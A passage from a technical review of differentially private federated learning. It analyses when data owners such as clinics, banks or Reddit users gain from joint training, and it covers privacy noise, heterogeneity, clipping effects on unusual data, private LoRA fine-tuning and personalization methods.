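The paper's abstract states that more than 10 owners with at least 10,000 records and an ε of at least 1 are enough, but the paper's own numbers contradict this. Its curve for the loan data, which matches runs with three banks, implies a relative excess error of 21/(Nε²) for N banks with 10,000 loans each. The two reported thresholds are consistent with each other on this curve, since the error is 0.042 for 5 banks at ε = 10 and 0.034 for 100 banks at ε = 2.5. For 10 banks at ε = 1 it is 2.1, which means a training error about three times that of the non-private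 joint model. On this curve, matching the error at the reported thresholds with ε = 1 would take between 500 and 625 banks.

Part of the problem is that the algorithm wastes privacy budget. It gives each answer ε/1,000, as if one bank might answer all 1,000 times, but with ten banks each answers about 100 times. If a rule limited every bank to 130 answers, each answer could use ε/130, and the noise variance would fall by a factor of 59. The excess error for ten banks at ε = 1 would then be about 0.036, close to break-even. Gaussian noise would reduce the variance by a further factor of about 7 at δ = 10⁻⁸, because its standard deviation needs to grow only with the square root of the number of answers. The reported thresholds therefore reflect this particular algorithm more than joint training in general.

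The second experiment used hospital discharges in New York State to predict how long patients stay. Of the 86 hospitals with at least 10,000 records, eight gained from joining at ε = 10. But Farokhi and colleagues measured every model's error on the pooled training records of all 86 hospitals. The eight included two children's hospitals and a cancer hospital, whose local models would fit the general patient population badly. The result therefore doesn't show that the shared model was better for those hospitals' own patients.

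Measuring error on each hospital's own training records would not have solved this. A local linear model minimises exactly that error, so local training would have won in all 86 cases. Only a test on new patients from the same hospital can show whether joint training beats local training there, and neither paper reports one. Pooled data are less of a problem for the loan experiment if the imaginary banks, which are consecutive slices of one lender's records, have similar customers.

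### Gaps in the theory

With enough rounds, the bound in the second paper has two terms, one proportional to (1/n²) · Σ 1/ε_i² and the other to its square root. For N equal owners, these expressions fall as 1/N and 1/√N, but the constants multiplying them grow with N. In the proof, the first constant grows as N², so the first term grows in proportion to N, and the second term grows even faster. As stated, the theorem therefore gives a worse guarantee for a larger group. The evidence that larger groups do better comes from the experiments and from treating the constants as fixed.

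Both papers also use training steps that are too small for their proofs. Wu and colleagues use a step of ρ/(T²k) in round k, which cancels the T² in the noise variance, but the T steps then add up to only about ρ · ln(T)/T². As T grows, this sum approaches zero and the model stays close to where it started, whereas the theorem requires it to come close to the best fit. The algorithm of Farokhi and colleagues has the same defect. In practice, a suitable ρ can compensate for the small steps at a given T, and Wu and colleagues ran their experiments with a second algorithm that takes larger steps.

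The formula for the noise variance also leaves out the number of parameters. A gradient has one entry for each parameter, and each entry needs its own random draw of noise, so for a model with d parameters, the expected squared length of the noise is d times what the formula gives. This matters little for a linear model with ten features but a great deal for a neural network.

More recent work repairs most of this. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* considers owners whose records all follow the same pattern. For M owners of equal size, the expected squared error of the parameters is, apart from constants and logarithms,

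d/n + M·d²/(n²μ²),

where μ is a privacy budget on a different scale, equal to sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The first term is the sampling error, which Wu and colleagues leave out. The second has the same form as their bound, because 1/μ² added up over M owners is M/μ². The matching lower bound means that no algorithm can do much better under these conditions.

Reshef and Levy (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization*, reach a similar result for convex models in general. They measure the expected error on new data and point out that guarantees for training error lead to weaker guarantees when carried over to new data. If the owners don't trust the coordinator, the excess error is of the order of

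1/√n + √(M·d)/(εn).

With a trusted coordinator, the factor √M disappears. Both rates match known lower bounds.

Both formulas imply, as a rule of thumb, that the noise matters less than the sampling error if each owner has more than about d/ε² records, or d/μ² on the other scale, regardless of how many owners take part. If each owner has 10,000 records and ε = 0.5, this holds for models with up to about 2,500 parameters.

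The first formula also gives a rough break-even number. Local training without noise has an error of about d/n_i, so joining is better when

M > 1 + d/(n_iμ²).

With 10,000 records each and μ = 0.1, two owners are enough for a model with 10 parameters, while a model with 1,000 parameters needs 12. The formula omits constants, so these numbers only illustrate the trend.

### Algorithms that need less noise

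Because of the lower bounds, better algorithms can't remove the cost of noise altogether. They can avoid adding more than necessary, and one way is to use fewer rounds. *Statistical Limits* compares four methods under the same privacy guarantee:

| Method | Rounds of communication | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step per round | Grows with the logarithm of n | Near-optimal |
| Averaging locally trained models once | 1 | Suboptimal with many small owners |
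| Averaging once, then gradient steps | Grows with the logarithm of M | Near-optimal |
| Averaging once, then one improved local step | 2 | Near-optimal unless there are very many owners |

The extra step in the last method is a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In effect, the number of owners, M, must be much smaller than the square of the number of records per owner. If each clinic has 100 records, there must be far fewer than 10,000 clinics. Averaging once without the extra step has a bias that becomes serious when there are more owners than records per owner.

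Reshef and Levy study training rounds in which only some owners take part. Earlier methods for this case had an extra error factor of √(M/m) when m of M owners participated, which doubles the error bound if a quarter of the owners participate in each round. Their algorithm removes this factor by making each owner's noise partly cancel over successive rounds and by adjusting the noise to the number of rounds the owner joins. It uses each record in only one round, so computation grows in proportion to the number of records, as in ordinary training.

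Giving every owner the same amount of noise is also wasteful. In large federations, owners often report to a regional aggregator, which forwards only the combined update. An owner in a region with twenty others is hidden by their noise as well as its own, while an owner alone in its region is hidden only by its own. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, calculate how to divide a fixed amount of total noise among regions so that the worst-protected owner is as safe as possible. At an owner-level ε of 0.99, this improved accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points on images and 12.2 on text. The gain was zero when all regions were equally exposed, as their theory predicts. The protection applies only against an observer above the regional level. Owners in large regions add less noise than they would under equal noise, so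 they have to trust their own aggregator more.

Random sampling also strengthens the privacy guarantee. If a procedure uses a randomly chosen 5% of an owner's records and an observer can't tell which, a guarantee of ε = 1 for the chosen records becomes at most ε = 0.1 for the whole dataset. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with random participation of the owners. It also splits each model in two, and an owner adds noise only to the part it shares. The part the owner keeps needs no noise unless the owner releases it, but it doesn't benefit directly from the other owners' data.

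### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Large models have millions or billions of parameters, far more than the d/ε² rule allows for most owners. Owners can instead start from a model trained on public data by someone else, keep its parameters fixed and train a small addition. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of parameters and trains only B and A. For a table of 1,024 by 1,024 parameters and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trained parameters from about a million to 16,384. The noise vector then has 64 times fewer entries, so its norm is typically an eighth as large.

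Multiplying the two tables causes a new problem. If both contain noise, their product is

(B + noise_B)(A + noise_A) = BA + B·noise_A + noise_B·A + noise_B·noise_A,

and the last term grows with the square of the noise level. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, found that LoRA distorts the model less than full training when the noise is small but more when it is large. The advantage can therefore disappear for exactly those owners who want strong privacy.

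Their remedy is to update B and A in alternate steps, so that the last term never arises within a step, and to smooth the noisy gradients. They tested it with eight owners who had dissimilar data and fine-tuned an image model on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. At ε = 1, accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary LoRA and 43.9% for the best earlier method. Tightening the budget from ε = 3 to ε = 1 lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. The gains were smaller on language tasks, where ordinary LoRA already did well. For example, accuracy in recognising whether a film review is positive rose from 90.7% to 92.7%.

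These budgets describe privacy against outsiders who see the results of training. The coordinator sees more, and the paper's formula for the coordinator multiplies ε by √(N/q), where N is the number of owners and q is the share of them that takes part in each round. In the image test, ε = 1 becomes 4. In the language tests, which had 20 owners with a fifth taking part in each round, it becomes 10. The larger number is the relevant one for owners who don't trust the coordinator.

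If they do trust it, the coordinator can add the noise. Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, have it multiply each owner's two tables first, average the products and then split the average into two thin tables again, adding noise during the split. With six owners fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large, the average accuracy over four datasets was:

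| Record-level ε | Ordinary LoRA | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.5% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| 9 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| No privacy | 88.0% | 89.5% |

Accuracy depends heavily on when the noise is added. At ε = 3, it fell to 60.6% when the coordinator added noise after the split instead of during it. Membership inference attacks were correct up to 61% of the time without privacy protection, but did about as well as guessing once noise was added, even at ε = 9. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) selects which of the two tables to update for each layer in every round. It reports gains of up to 7.5 points over other LoRA methods on a standard set of language tasks.

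The reported comparisons are between methods of joint training, so they don't show whether an owner would do better alone. An owner that fine-tunes a pretrained model locally also benefits from the public data used to pretrain it, and it adds no noise. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, joint training at ε = 3 was 4.3 points less accurate than joint training without privacy. Joining therefore improves an owner's accuracy only if its local fine-tuning would fall more than 4.3 points short of the non-private joint model. Each of the six owners held a sixth of a large dataset, and with that much data, local fine-tuning may well come within 4.3 points.

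## Who gains and who loses when the owners' data differ?

In the averaging example, every owner was estimating the same number. In practice, a clinic in a retirement town will see more patients return than one near a university, so their shared average is slightly wrong for both. Differences like this add an error that doesn't shrink as the group grows.

### How different can the owners be?

Suppose the clinics' true averages vary around a common centre with variance h², and each clinic uses the plain mean of N noisy messages. Sampling error and privacy noise still contribute (s²/n + a²)/N. The differences between clinics add a second part. A clinic's own average has a weight of only 1/N in the mean, so the mean misses (N−1)/N of that clinic's distance from the centre. It also picks up 1/N of each other clinic's distance. The expected squares add up to

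h² · [(N−1)²/N² + (N−1)/N²] = h²(N−1)/N.

The total is smaller than the local error s²/n if

a² < (N−1)(s²/n − h²).

When h² = 0, this is the earlier break-even condition. If h² is at least s²/n, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no number of participants is enough. The table applies the condition to the clinics with 100 patients (s²/n = 1), using ε = 0.5 and the usual noise formula (a² = 3.02). The second column gives h in percentage points of the readmission rate.

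| h² | Typical distance from the centre | Break-even number, owner-added noise | Break-even number, aggregate noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 points | 32 | 7 |
| 1 or more | 5 points or more | None | None |

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derived the threshold for the case without privacy noise. If each owner has n records, joining reduces their expected error when n < s²/h² and increases it when n > s²/h². The same rule holds for linear regression when each owner has many more records than the model has coefficients. Privacy noise doesn't change this threshold. It only raises the number of participants needed when the owners are similar enough to gain, so a trusted coordinator can't make joint training beneficial for a group with h² above 1.

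Large owners reach the threshold first. Clinics with 100 patients can gain from a shared average as long as their true rates typically lie within 5 points of the centre. For clinics with 10,000 patients, the limit is 0.5 points. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with s² = 10 and h² = 1, where the threshold is 10 records. When three owners with 5 records each join, their error falls from 2 to 1.3, but with 25 records each it doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If two owners have 5 records and one has 25, and the mean weights them by size, the small owners' error falls from 2 to 1.55 and the large owner's rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41.

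These are averages over all the owners who might be in such a group, and a particular owner can have a very different result. In a very large group the noise averages out, and a clinic's error is the square of its own distance from the centre. If the true averages follow a normal distribution and h² = 0.5, the average clinic halves its error, but 16% of clinics do worse than they would alone. At h² = 1 the average gain is zero, because about two thirds of the clinics gain and the losses of the other third cancel those gains.

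### Which Reddit users did better alone?

Yu and colleagues measured this split by comparing shared and local next-word prediction models for 80,000 Reddit users. The shared model had 10 million parameters and trained for 5,000 rounds, with 100 users in each round. Each user had written 150 to 500 posts in one month, and the latest tenth of those posts served as the test set.

They repeated the comparison with the CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 artificial owners in unequal mixtures of the ten classes. Both tasks used three ways of combining the owners' updates. The third takes the median update for each parameter instead of the mean, which limits the damage a malicious participant can do.

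| How the coordinator combined updates | Reddit users better off alone | Image owners better off alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.22% | 1 of 100 |
| Averaging with clipping and privacy noise | 21.16% | 11 of 100 |
| Median | 52.15% | 34 of 100 |

The privacy noise in this experiment was too small to give a meaningful guarantee. Yu and colleagues clipped each update to a length of 15, so one user among 100 could shift the average by at most 0.15. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a ratio of noise to maximum shift of 0.067. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) needed a ratio of at least 0.7 to keep ε below 10 in a test on handwritten digits. A rough calculation for the Reddit model puts the owner-level ε in the hundreds.

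Even so, Yu and colleagues report that the model did not converge with more noise. This is because the noise adds up over many parameters. Noise of 0.01 on each of 10 million parameters has a typical total length of about 32, more than twice the maximum length of a clipped update. Such a group would need far more users per round to get both a strong privacy guarantee and a usable model, so the 21.16% probably understates how many users would lose with that guarantee.

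The users who did better alone used few, simple words, but in sentences unlike anyone else's. One example just repeats "gucci gang". A small local model learns such a pattern easily, but learning it would do little to improve the shared model's accuracy across all users.

These users also contributed little to the other users' models. When Yu and colleagues retrained the plain model without the 7,377 users who had done better alone, mean accuracy stayed at 20.0%, and only 1.34% of the remaining users got a less accurate model than before. A large federation can therefore lose its most unusual members with little effect on the rest, though one departure would matter much more in a group of five hospitals.

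### Why do clipping and noise hurt unusual data most?

Clipping and noise treat every record, or every owner's update, by the same rule. The rule has unequal effects because unusual data produce different gradients:

1. Early in training, the model learns the common patterns. The gradients of typical records become short, because the model already predicts those records well. Unusual records still have long gradients.
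2. If the clipping limit is 1, a gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is, while one of length 10 loses nine tenths of its influence.
3. The coordinator or owner adds up the clipped gradients. Twenty-five similar records can pull the model up to 25 units in one direction, while two unusual records can pull it at most 2 units in theirs.
4. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it can drown out a pull of 2 units but hardly affects one of 25.
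5. Learning the unusual pattern would take more rounds, and each further round uses up more of the privacy budget.

Record-level protection clips each patient's contribution separately, so a hospital is at a disadvantage if many of its patients are unusual for the group. Owner-level protection instead clips the hospital's whole update.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the effect on handwritten digits by cutting the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. A random batch of 256 images then contained only two or three 8s. Without clipping or noise, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. With both, at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s.

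Clipping and noise do more harm together than separately because large gradients normally overcome the noise, and clipping prevents this. At the end of training, the gradients of the 8s still had an average length of 110, which clipping reduced to 1. Training for longer did not close the gap. An owner with mostly 8s would have lost 20 points of accuracy, even though the model's overall accuracy barely fell.

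The same paper found larger losses for darker-skinned faces, for tweets in African-American English and for rare animal classes. Group size alone didn't determine the loss. Reptiles were relatively rare in the training data, but the private model still classified them well. In a federated model of Reddit posts, users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words lost accuracy, while those with extremely small vocabularies gained, because the private model tended to predict the most popular words.

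Later work qualifies these results. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared two groups in each of six datasets at ε = 5. Privacy lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between the groups on four. Which datasets showed a wider gap depended on the performance measure. On census income data, for example, the accuracy gap grew, but the gap in how well the model ranked people did not.

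Demelius and colleagues also tested an earlier suggestion that the gap comes from reusing training settings chosen for non-private models. Choosing settings for private training raised accuracy in every case and narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets, but eliminated it on only one. Searching for good settings also leaks some information, which the stated ε usually leaves out.

### Choosing the clipping limit

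Some algorithms adjust the clipping limit during training to match typical gradient lengths. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can eliminate a minority's influence on the result. In the paper's example, 60% of the values are near 0 and 40% near 1, so the correct average is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink and the algorithm lowers the limit to match. Eventually every gradient has the same tiny length, so the larger group determines the result and the estimate ends at 0.

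The median depends on whether each value lies above or below it, and hardly at all on how far away the value is. Median-based aggregation treats values the same way, which may be why it did so badly for Reddit users.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by setting a minimum for the limit. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points over unrestricted adjustment and by 5 points over a constant limit. However, a higher limit requires more noise for the same ε. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a smaller limit can therefore delay the accuracy gap as the budget tightens. A group therefore has to test several limits, ideally checking accuracy for each owner.

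### How much does local adaptation restore?

In the averaging example, a clinic can again mix its own clean average with the mean of the other clinics' messages. As an estimate of this clinic's true average, that mean has an error of

h² + (h² + s²/n + a²)/(N−1).

The best weights are again inversely proportional to the error. The earlier weights were calculated for h² = 0, so they would give the other clinics too much influence. For ten clinics at ε = 0.5 with h² = 1, the others' mean has an error of 1.56. Mixing it with the clinic's own average gives an error of 0.61, compared with 1.30 for the plain mean and 1 for local training.

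If the owner knows h², mixing always reduces its expected error, however different the clinics are. Donahue and Kleinberg proved this without privacy noise. But the expected error is an average over possible owners, and some of them will lose by mixing. The next table shows very large groups with normally distributed true averages, where the privacy noise has averaged out and the local error is 1.

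| h² | Average error, shared mean | Clinics worse off | Average error, best mix | Clinics worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.33 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 32% | 0.50 | 8% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 62% | 0.80 | 13% |

For trained models, further training on the owner's own records has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues tested three approaches that an owner can use without anyone else's cooperation:

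- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training, either of all parameters or only of the last layer.
- Multi-task learning adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. The penalty is (λ/2) · Σ F_i(A_i − G_i)², where G_i is a parameter of the shared model, A_i is its adapted value and F_i measures how much the shared model's predictions depend on it. Parameters that matter little can move freely.
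- Knowledge distillation adds a penalty for making predictions that differ from the shared model's, whatever happens to the parameters.

The two penalties keep a model from fitting a small local dataset too closely. In the averaging example, a squared penalty of this type gives exactly the best mix if its strength matches the two errors. In the experiments, retraining only the last layer worked best for the plain Reddit model. When the shared model used privacy noise or the median, multi-task learning did better for users with inaccurate local models.

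This table shows how much adaptation reversed the harm. The accuracy columns are averages in percentage points, and the last column covers the 79,097 Reddit users with enough usable text and all 100 image owners.

| Task and method | Lost compared with plain averaging | Gained by adaptation | Still better off alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, plain averaging | – | 2.32 | 0.04% |
| Reddit, privacy noise | 1.42 | 2.12 | 1.85% |
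| Reddit, median | 2.81 | 2.12 | 18.72% |
| Images, plain averaging | – | 2.98 | None |
| Images, privacy noise | 7.83 | 6.83 | None |
| Images, median | 11.89 | 6.34 | None |

Adaptation therefore gave almost every owner a reason to join, except under median aggregation. The gains made up for the lost accuracy only in the Reddit model with privacy noise, although Yu and colleagues describe them that way more generally. Even there, adaptation improved the plain model just as much, leaving the private model about 1.6 points behind, compared with 1.4 before. On images, adaptation narrowed the gap from 7.8 to 4.0 points.

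The results also seem to count only the best-performing technique for each user, so an owner that must choose a technique in advance may do slightly worse. As with a combined average, the owner must either keep the adapted model to itself or add noise to the adaptation as well.

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* found similar benefits for hospitals, with fine-tuning at each site matching or improving the shared model on all four prediction tasks. For tuberculosis, one fine-tuned version beat a model trained on the pooled records, which suggests that differences between sites mattered more for that task than access to the raw data.

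Adaptation can also help during training, while owners are still below their local baseline. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* evaluates personalised models and guarantees participants results at least as good as local training after an announced grace period. Owners then met their baseline in nearly all rounds when heterogeneity was low to moderate, but severe heterogeneity still reduced accuracy somewhat.

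### Who gained in recent studies?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 increasingly report results for each owner. Most find that owners with little data gain the most, as expected from the averaging example, and that a few owners lose, including some with little data and some with a lot.

In *FedIncome*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) divided Lending Club loans among 50 imaginary lenders, one for each US state, and trained a model to estimate borrowers' incomes. They tested it on each state's loans from the following year, a comparison missing from the earlier experiment with the 86 hospitals. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that the model explains.

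| Lenders | Average training loans | R² alone | R² joint | Share that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 smallest | 936 | 0.429 | 0.581 | 94% |
| 16 middle | 3,800 | 0.550 | 0.618 | 100% |
| 17 largest | 13,467 | 0.580 | 0.606 | 82% |

Four of the 50 lenders did worse with joint training than alone. California, New York and Texas each had more than 25,000 training loans and lost between 0.015 and 0.043. Hawaii had about 1,600 and lost the most, 0.079. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but size alone gives the wrong prediction for a small owner with an unusual population. The lenders added no privacy noise, and with an average gain of 0.027, the largest ones could tolerate little of it.

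Real hospitals with plenty of data gained even less. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems to train a model to predict the next event in a patient's record. Each system then used the model to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't.

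Joint training changed the three hospital systems' performance scores by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008 compared with their own models. Better federated algorithms would not have helped much, because even pooling all the records in one place, with longer training, improved on the local models by only 0.003 to 0.009. Local models became competitive at around 3,000 training examples, although the number varied between hospitals and measures. Even the smallest of the three systems had about 15,000 examples.

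Smaller hospitals gained more in a simulated collaboration on spinal X-rays. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* reports the error in estimating the tilt of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. At the two hospitals with few images, joint training reduced the mean error from 11.1 to 5.4 degrees and from 16.5 to 6.9 degrees. At two larger hospitals, the error fell from 5.9 to 5.1 degrees and from 6.5 to 4.9 degrees.

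The average result can also improve while some owners lose, if the weakest owners improve a lot. In *FedPref* (2026), six sites trained a model to extract structured findings from radiology reports. Two sites did better alone, even though joint training raised the mean score (F1, which accounts for both missed and false findings) from 66.6 to 69.1 out of 100 and the worst site's score from 59.0 to 68.1.

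The best time to stop training may also differ between centres. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a real collaboration in which three centres trained a model for 50 rounds. The later rounds improved the model at some centres and made it worse at others, but the system kept only the final version. Letting each centre save the version that performs best on its own validation data would avoid some of these losses with little extra effort.

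### Does a pretrained model help?

Pretraining on public data improves both local and joint training, so whether it makes joining more attractive depends on how well the public data match the owners' data.

Pretraining can reduce accuracy when owners' data differ. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) tested an image model with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised the accuracy of plain federated averaging from 73.4% to 84.5% when owners had similar data, but lowered it from 41.5% to 37.9% when their data differed strongly. A method that normalises the features inside the model avoided the drop and reached 56.8%, so the harm came from combining pretraining with plain averaging.

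Pretraining on public data helps because the model then needs fewer training steps with privacy noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple type of neural network, that this benefit shrinks as an owner's data differ more from the public data. A children's hospital that fine-tunes a model pretrained mostly on adults' data would therefore lose more accuracy at the same ε than a general hospital would.

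For language models, *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) found that choosing a pretrained model suited to the subject of the texts improved results for the worst-off owner. The advantage was greatest when the smallest owner had very little data, and fell to about two thirds of that when every owner had six times as much data. So even with pretraining, most of the benefit still goes to owners that have little data of their own.

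## What changes when the owner's own model must also be private?

A hospital that wants to publish its model or sell access to it must add noise even when it trains alone. The noise makes its local model less accurate, so joining becomes more attractive.

Liu and colleagues studied this case in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022). Each owner sets its own ε and δ, and its final model must meet that guarantee for each of its own records. One hospital can choose ε = 0.5 while another, under different laws, chooses ε = 5.

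### Why joining uses up no extra privacy

Whether or not it joins, an owner spreads its privacy budget over the planned number of rounds and runs DP-SGD on its own records. The only difference is that an owner that joins also sends each noisy update to the coordinator and receives an average. Averaging and redistributing the updates leaves each owner's ε unchanged, because these steps don't use the records and further calculation on a differentially private result doesn't weaken its guarantee. The usual accounting for DP-SGD already assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate model. In practice, seeing all the updates may still help an attacker more than seeing only the final model, but the same formal limit applies to both.

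Under owner-level protection, by contrast, an owner can train alone without noise and has to add it only if it joins.

In *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) let every patient choose a privacy budget. If a hospital had a single budget, it would have to use the one chosen by its most cautious patient. Instead, the hospital picks records at random for each training step and picks cautious patients' records less often, which lowers those patients' privacy loss. The shared model was significantly more accurate than models trained with methods that ignore individual preferences. Such schemes are still unusual, and Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most methods assume one budget for all owners.

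### How noise reverses the comparison

In the averaging example, a clinic that must publish a private figure has a local error of s²/n + a². If N clinics share the plain mean of their noisy averages, the error is

(s²/n + a²)/N + h²(N−1)/N.

Subtracting this from the local error leaves (N−1)/N times the difference between s²/n + a² and h². Joining is therefore better whenever

h² < s²/n + a².

The condition no longer depends on the number of owners, which affects how much a clinic gains or loses but not whether it gains. With clean local training, a clinic gained only if h² was below s²/n and the group was large enough.

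Suppose ten clinics have 100 patients each and h² = 2, which means their true readmission rates typically lie 7 percentage points from the centre. Without privacy, the local error is 1 and the shared error is 1.90, so each clinic does better training alone. At ε = 0.5, the usual noise formula gives a² = 3.02. This raises the local error to 4.02 but the shared error only to 2.20, because averaging cancels nine tenths of the noise variance. The two errors are equal at ε = 0.87, and joint training has the lower error at any smaller ε.

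Even with joint training, the published figure is no more accurate than the clinic's own clean average, whose error would still be 1. A clinic in this position can publish the joint figure and keep using its clean average for internal decisions.

Requiring the owner's own model to be private matters most for small owners. At ε = 0.5, clinics with 100 patients can differ from the centre by up to 10 points before joining stops helping them, compared with 5 points without noise. For clinics with 10,000 patients, even ε = 0.1 raises the limit only from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues make the same point about large banks that fit simple models to tables of data. If other banks' customers are different, local training will often still be the best choice.

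### Pulling each model towards the average

A clinic doesn't have to choose between its own noisy average and the shared one. Mean-regularised multi-task learning gives each owner a separate model and pulls all the models towards their mean throughout training. Owner k looks for the model w that minimises

F_k(w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − w̄‖²,

where F_k is the error on its own records and w̄ is the mean of all the owners' current models. The pull strength λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 each owner trains alone, and as λ grows the models move closer together. The pull itself uses up no privacy, because w̄ consists entirely of models that are already private.

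For averages, the solution is a weighted mean of the clinic's own noisy average, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and the shared one, with weight λ/(1 + λ). Liu and colleagues show that the best pull strength is

λ* = (s²/n + a²) / h².

The pull should be stronger when there is more noise and weaker when the owners differ more. This table applies the formulas to the ten clinics with h² = 2.

| ε | Error alone | Error of shared average | Error with the best pull | Best λ |
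|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 0.87 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.02 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 76.5 | 9.45 | 9.40 | 38 |

The pull helps most when training alone and sharing are equally good, where it removes 45% of the error. At ε = 0.1, the noise is so strong that the best pull gives almost exactly the shared average.

If the owners use different budgets, each needs its own λ. Suppose nine of the clinics use ε = 0.5 and the tenth uses 0.9. The tenth clinic's own average is less noisy than the others', so its best λ is about 0.9 instead of 2. If it uses ε = 0.1, no finite λ is large enough and it should adopt the shared average.

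### Where did this beat both extremes?

Liu and colleagues compared the method with local training and plain federated averaging, using the same ε for every owner. Both extremes were private too. Four of the datasets came from owners that really were separate:

| Dataset | Owners | Training records per owner | Prediction | ε where the pull helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 23 roadside sensors | 872–1,933 | Which of two vehicle types passed | About 0.5 |
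| School | 139 London schools | 15–175 | Exam scores | About 6 |
| GLEAM | 38 wearers of Google Glass | 699–776 | Whether the wearer is eating | About 1.5 |
| ADNI | 9 brain scanners | 45–2,685 | A measure related to Alzheimer's disease | About 4, with little gain |

Vehicle also showed the reversal itself. Local training was more accurate without privacy, and federated averaging was more accurate with it.

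The large ε for School fits the theory, because its owners have the fewest records and therefore the most noise at a given budget. The noise falls to the size of the differences between schools only at a looser budget. When Liu and colleagues trained on 20% of each school's records instead of 80%, federated averaging became better over a wider range of budgets, and the pull no longer reliably improved on federated averaging. The brain scans differed so much between machines that the best λ was close to zero at most budgets.

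CIFAR-10 photographs were divided among 30 artificial owners, each with five of the ten classes. The method also did at least as well as both extremes on this data, except under strong privacy. On Vehicle, it did worse than federated averaging at ε = 0.1 and 0.2.

This failure comes from the training steps, and the formulas for averages don't predict it. Each step moves the model toward the mean by the learning rate times λ times its distance from the mean. With a learning rate of 0.3 and λ = 10, both within the range that Liu and colleagues tried, the model moves three times that distance and ends up twice as far away on the other side. A smaller learning rate prevents the overshoot but slows learning from the data. Owners with very small budgets are therefore better off with plain federated averaging.

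These results are averages over owners, weighted by the number of test records, so they don't show how many owners gained. They also depend on how good the shared model is. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) presents a better algorithm for training a shared model under record-level protection. In a test with 25 owners, the new algorithm distinguished odd from even digits more accurately than an older one at every ε, even when only 18 owners responded in each round. But each owner only had to tell one odd digit from one even digit, and the test did not include private local training, which might do well on such an easy task.

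An entry using the method also won the pandemic-forecasting track of a competition run by the US and UK governments, as described in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* (Liu and Smith, 2023). It predicted who would be infected within a week, using simulated data on 7.7 million people in Virginia, split by region. The team chose an ε above 500, at which the formal guarantee rules out practically nothing. They relied instead on the noise as a practical defence, which several teams of attackers then tested. The win is therefore evidence that the method is easy to use on a large problem, but not that it works with a strong guarantee.

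### Why fine-tuning can bring the noise back

Fine-tuning a shared model on each user's records worked well for the Reddit users, who needed no protection from their own models. When the final model must also be private, every fine-tuning step needs noise too.

The noise from many steps builds up in a model like a random walk. During joint training, the coordinator averages the owners' independent random walks, which cancels most of the noise. Once fine-tuning starts, each owner's new noise is no longer averaged with the others'. On Vehicle, the accuracy lost to privacy grew quickly from that point, and the fine-tuned models could end up roughly as inaccurate as private local ones. In the averaging example, fine-tuning to the end would raise a clinic's error from the shared 2.20 back to its local 4.02.

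Fine-tuning can work, and on CIFAR-10 it beat private local training. An owner can also stop fine-tuning early, before much noise builds up, but the stopping point is then one more setting to choose. The pull avoids the problem because it acts until training ends.

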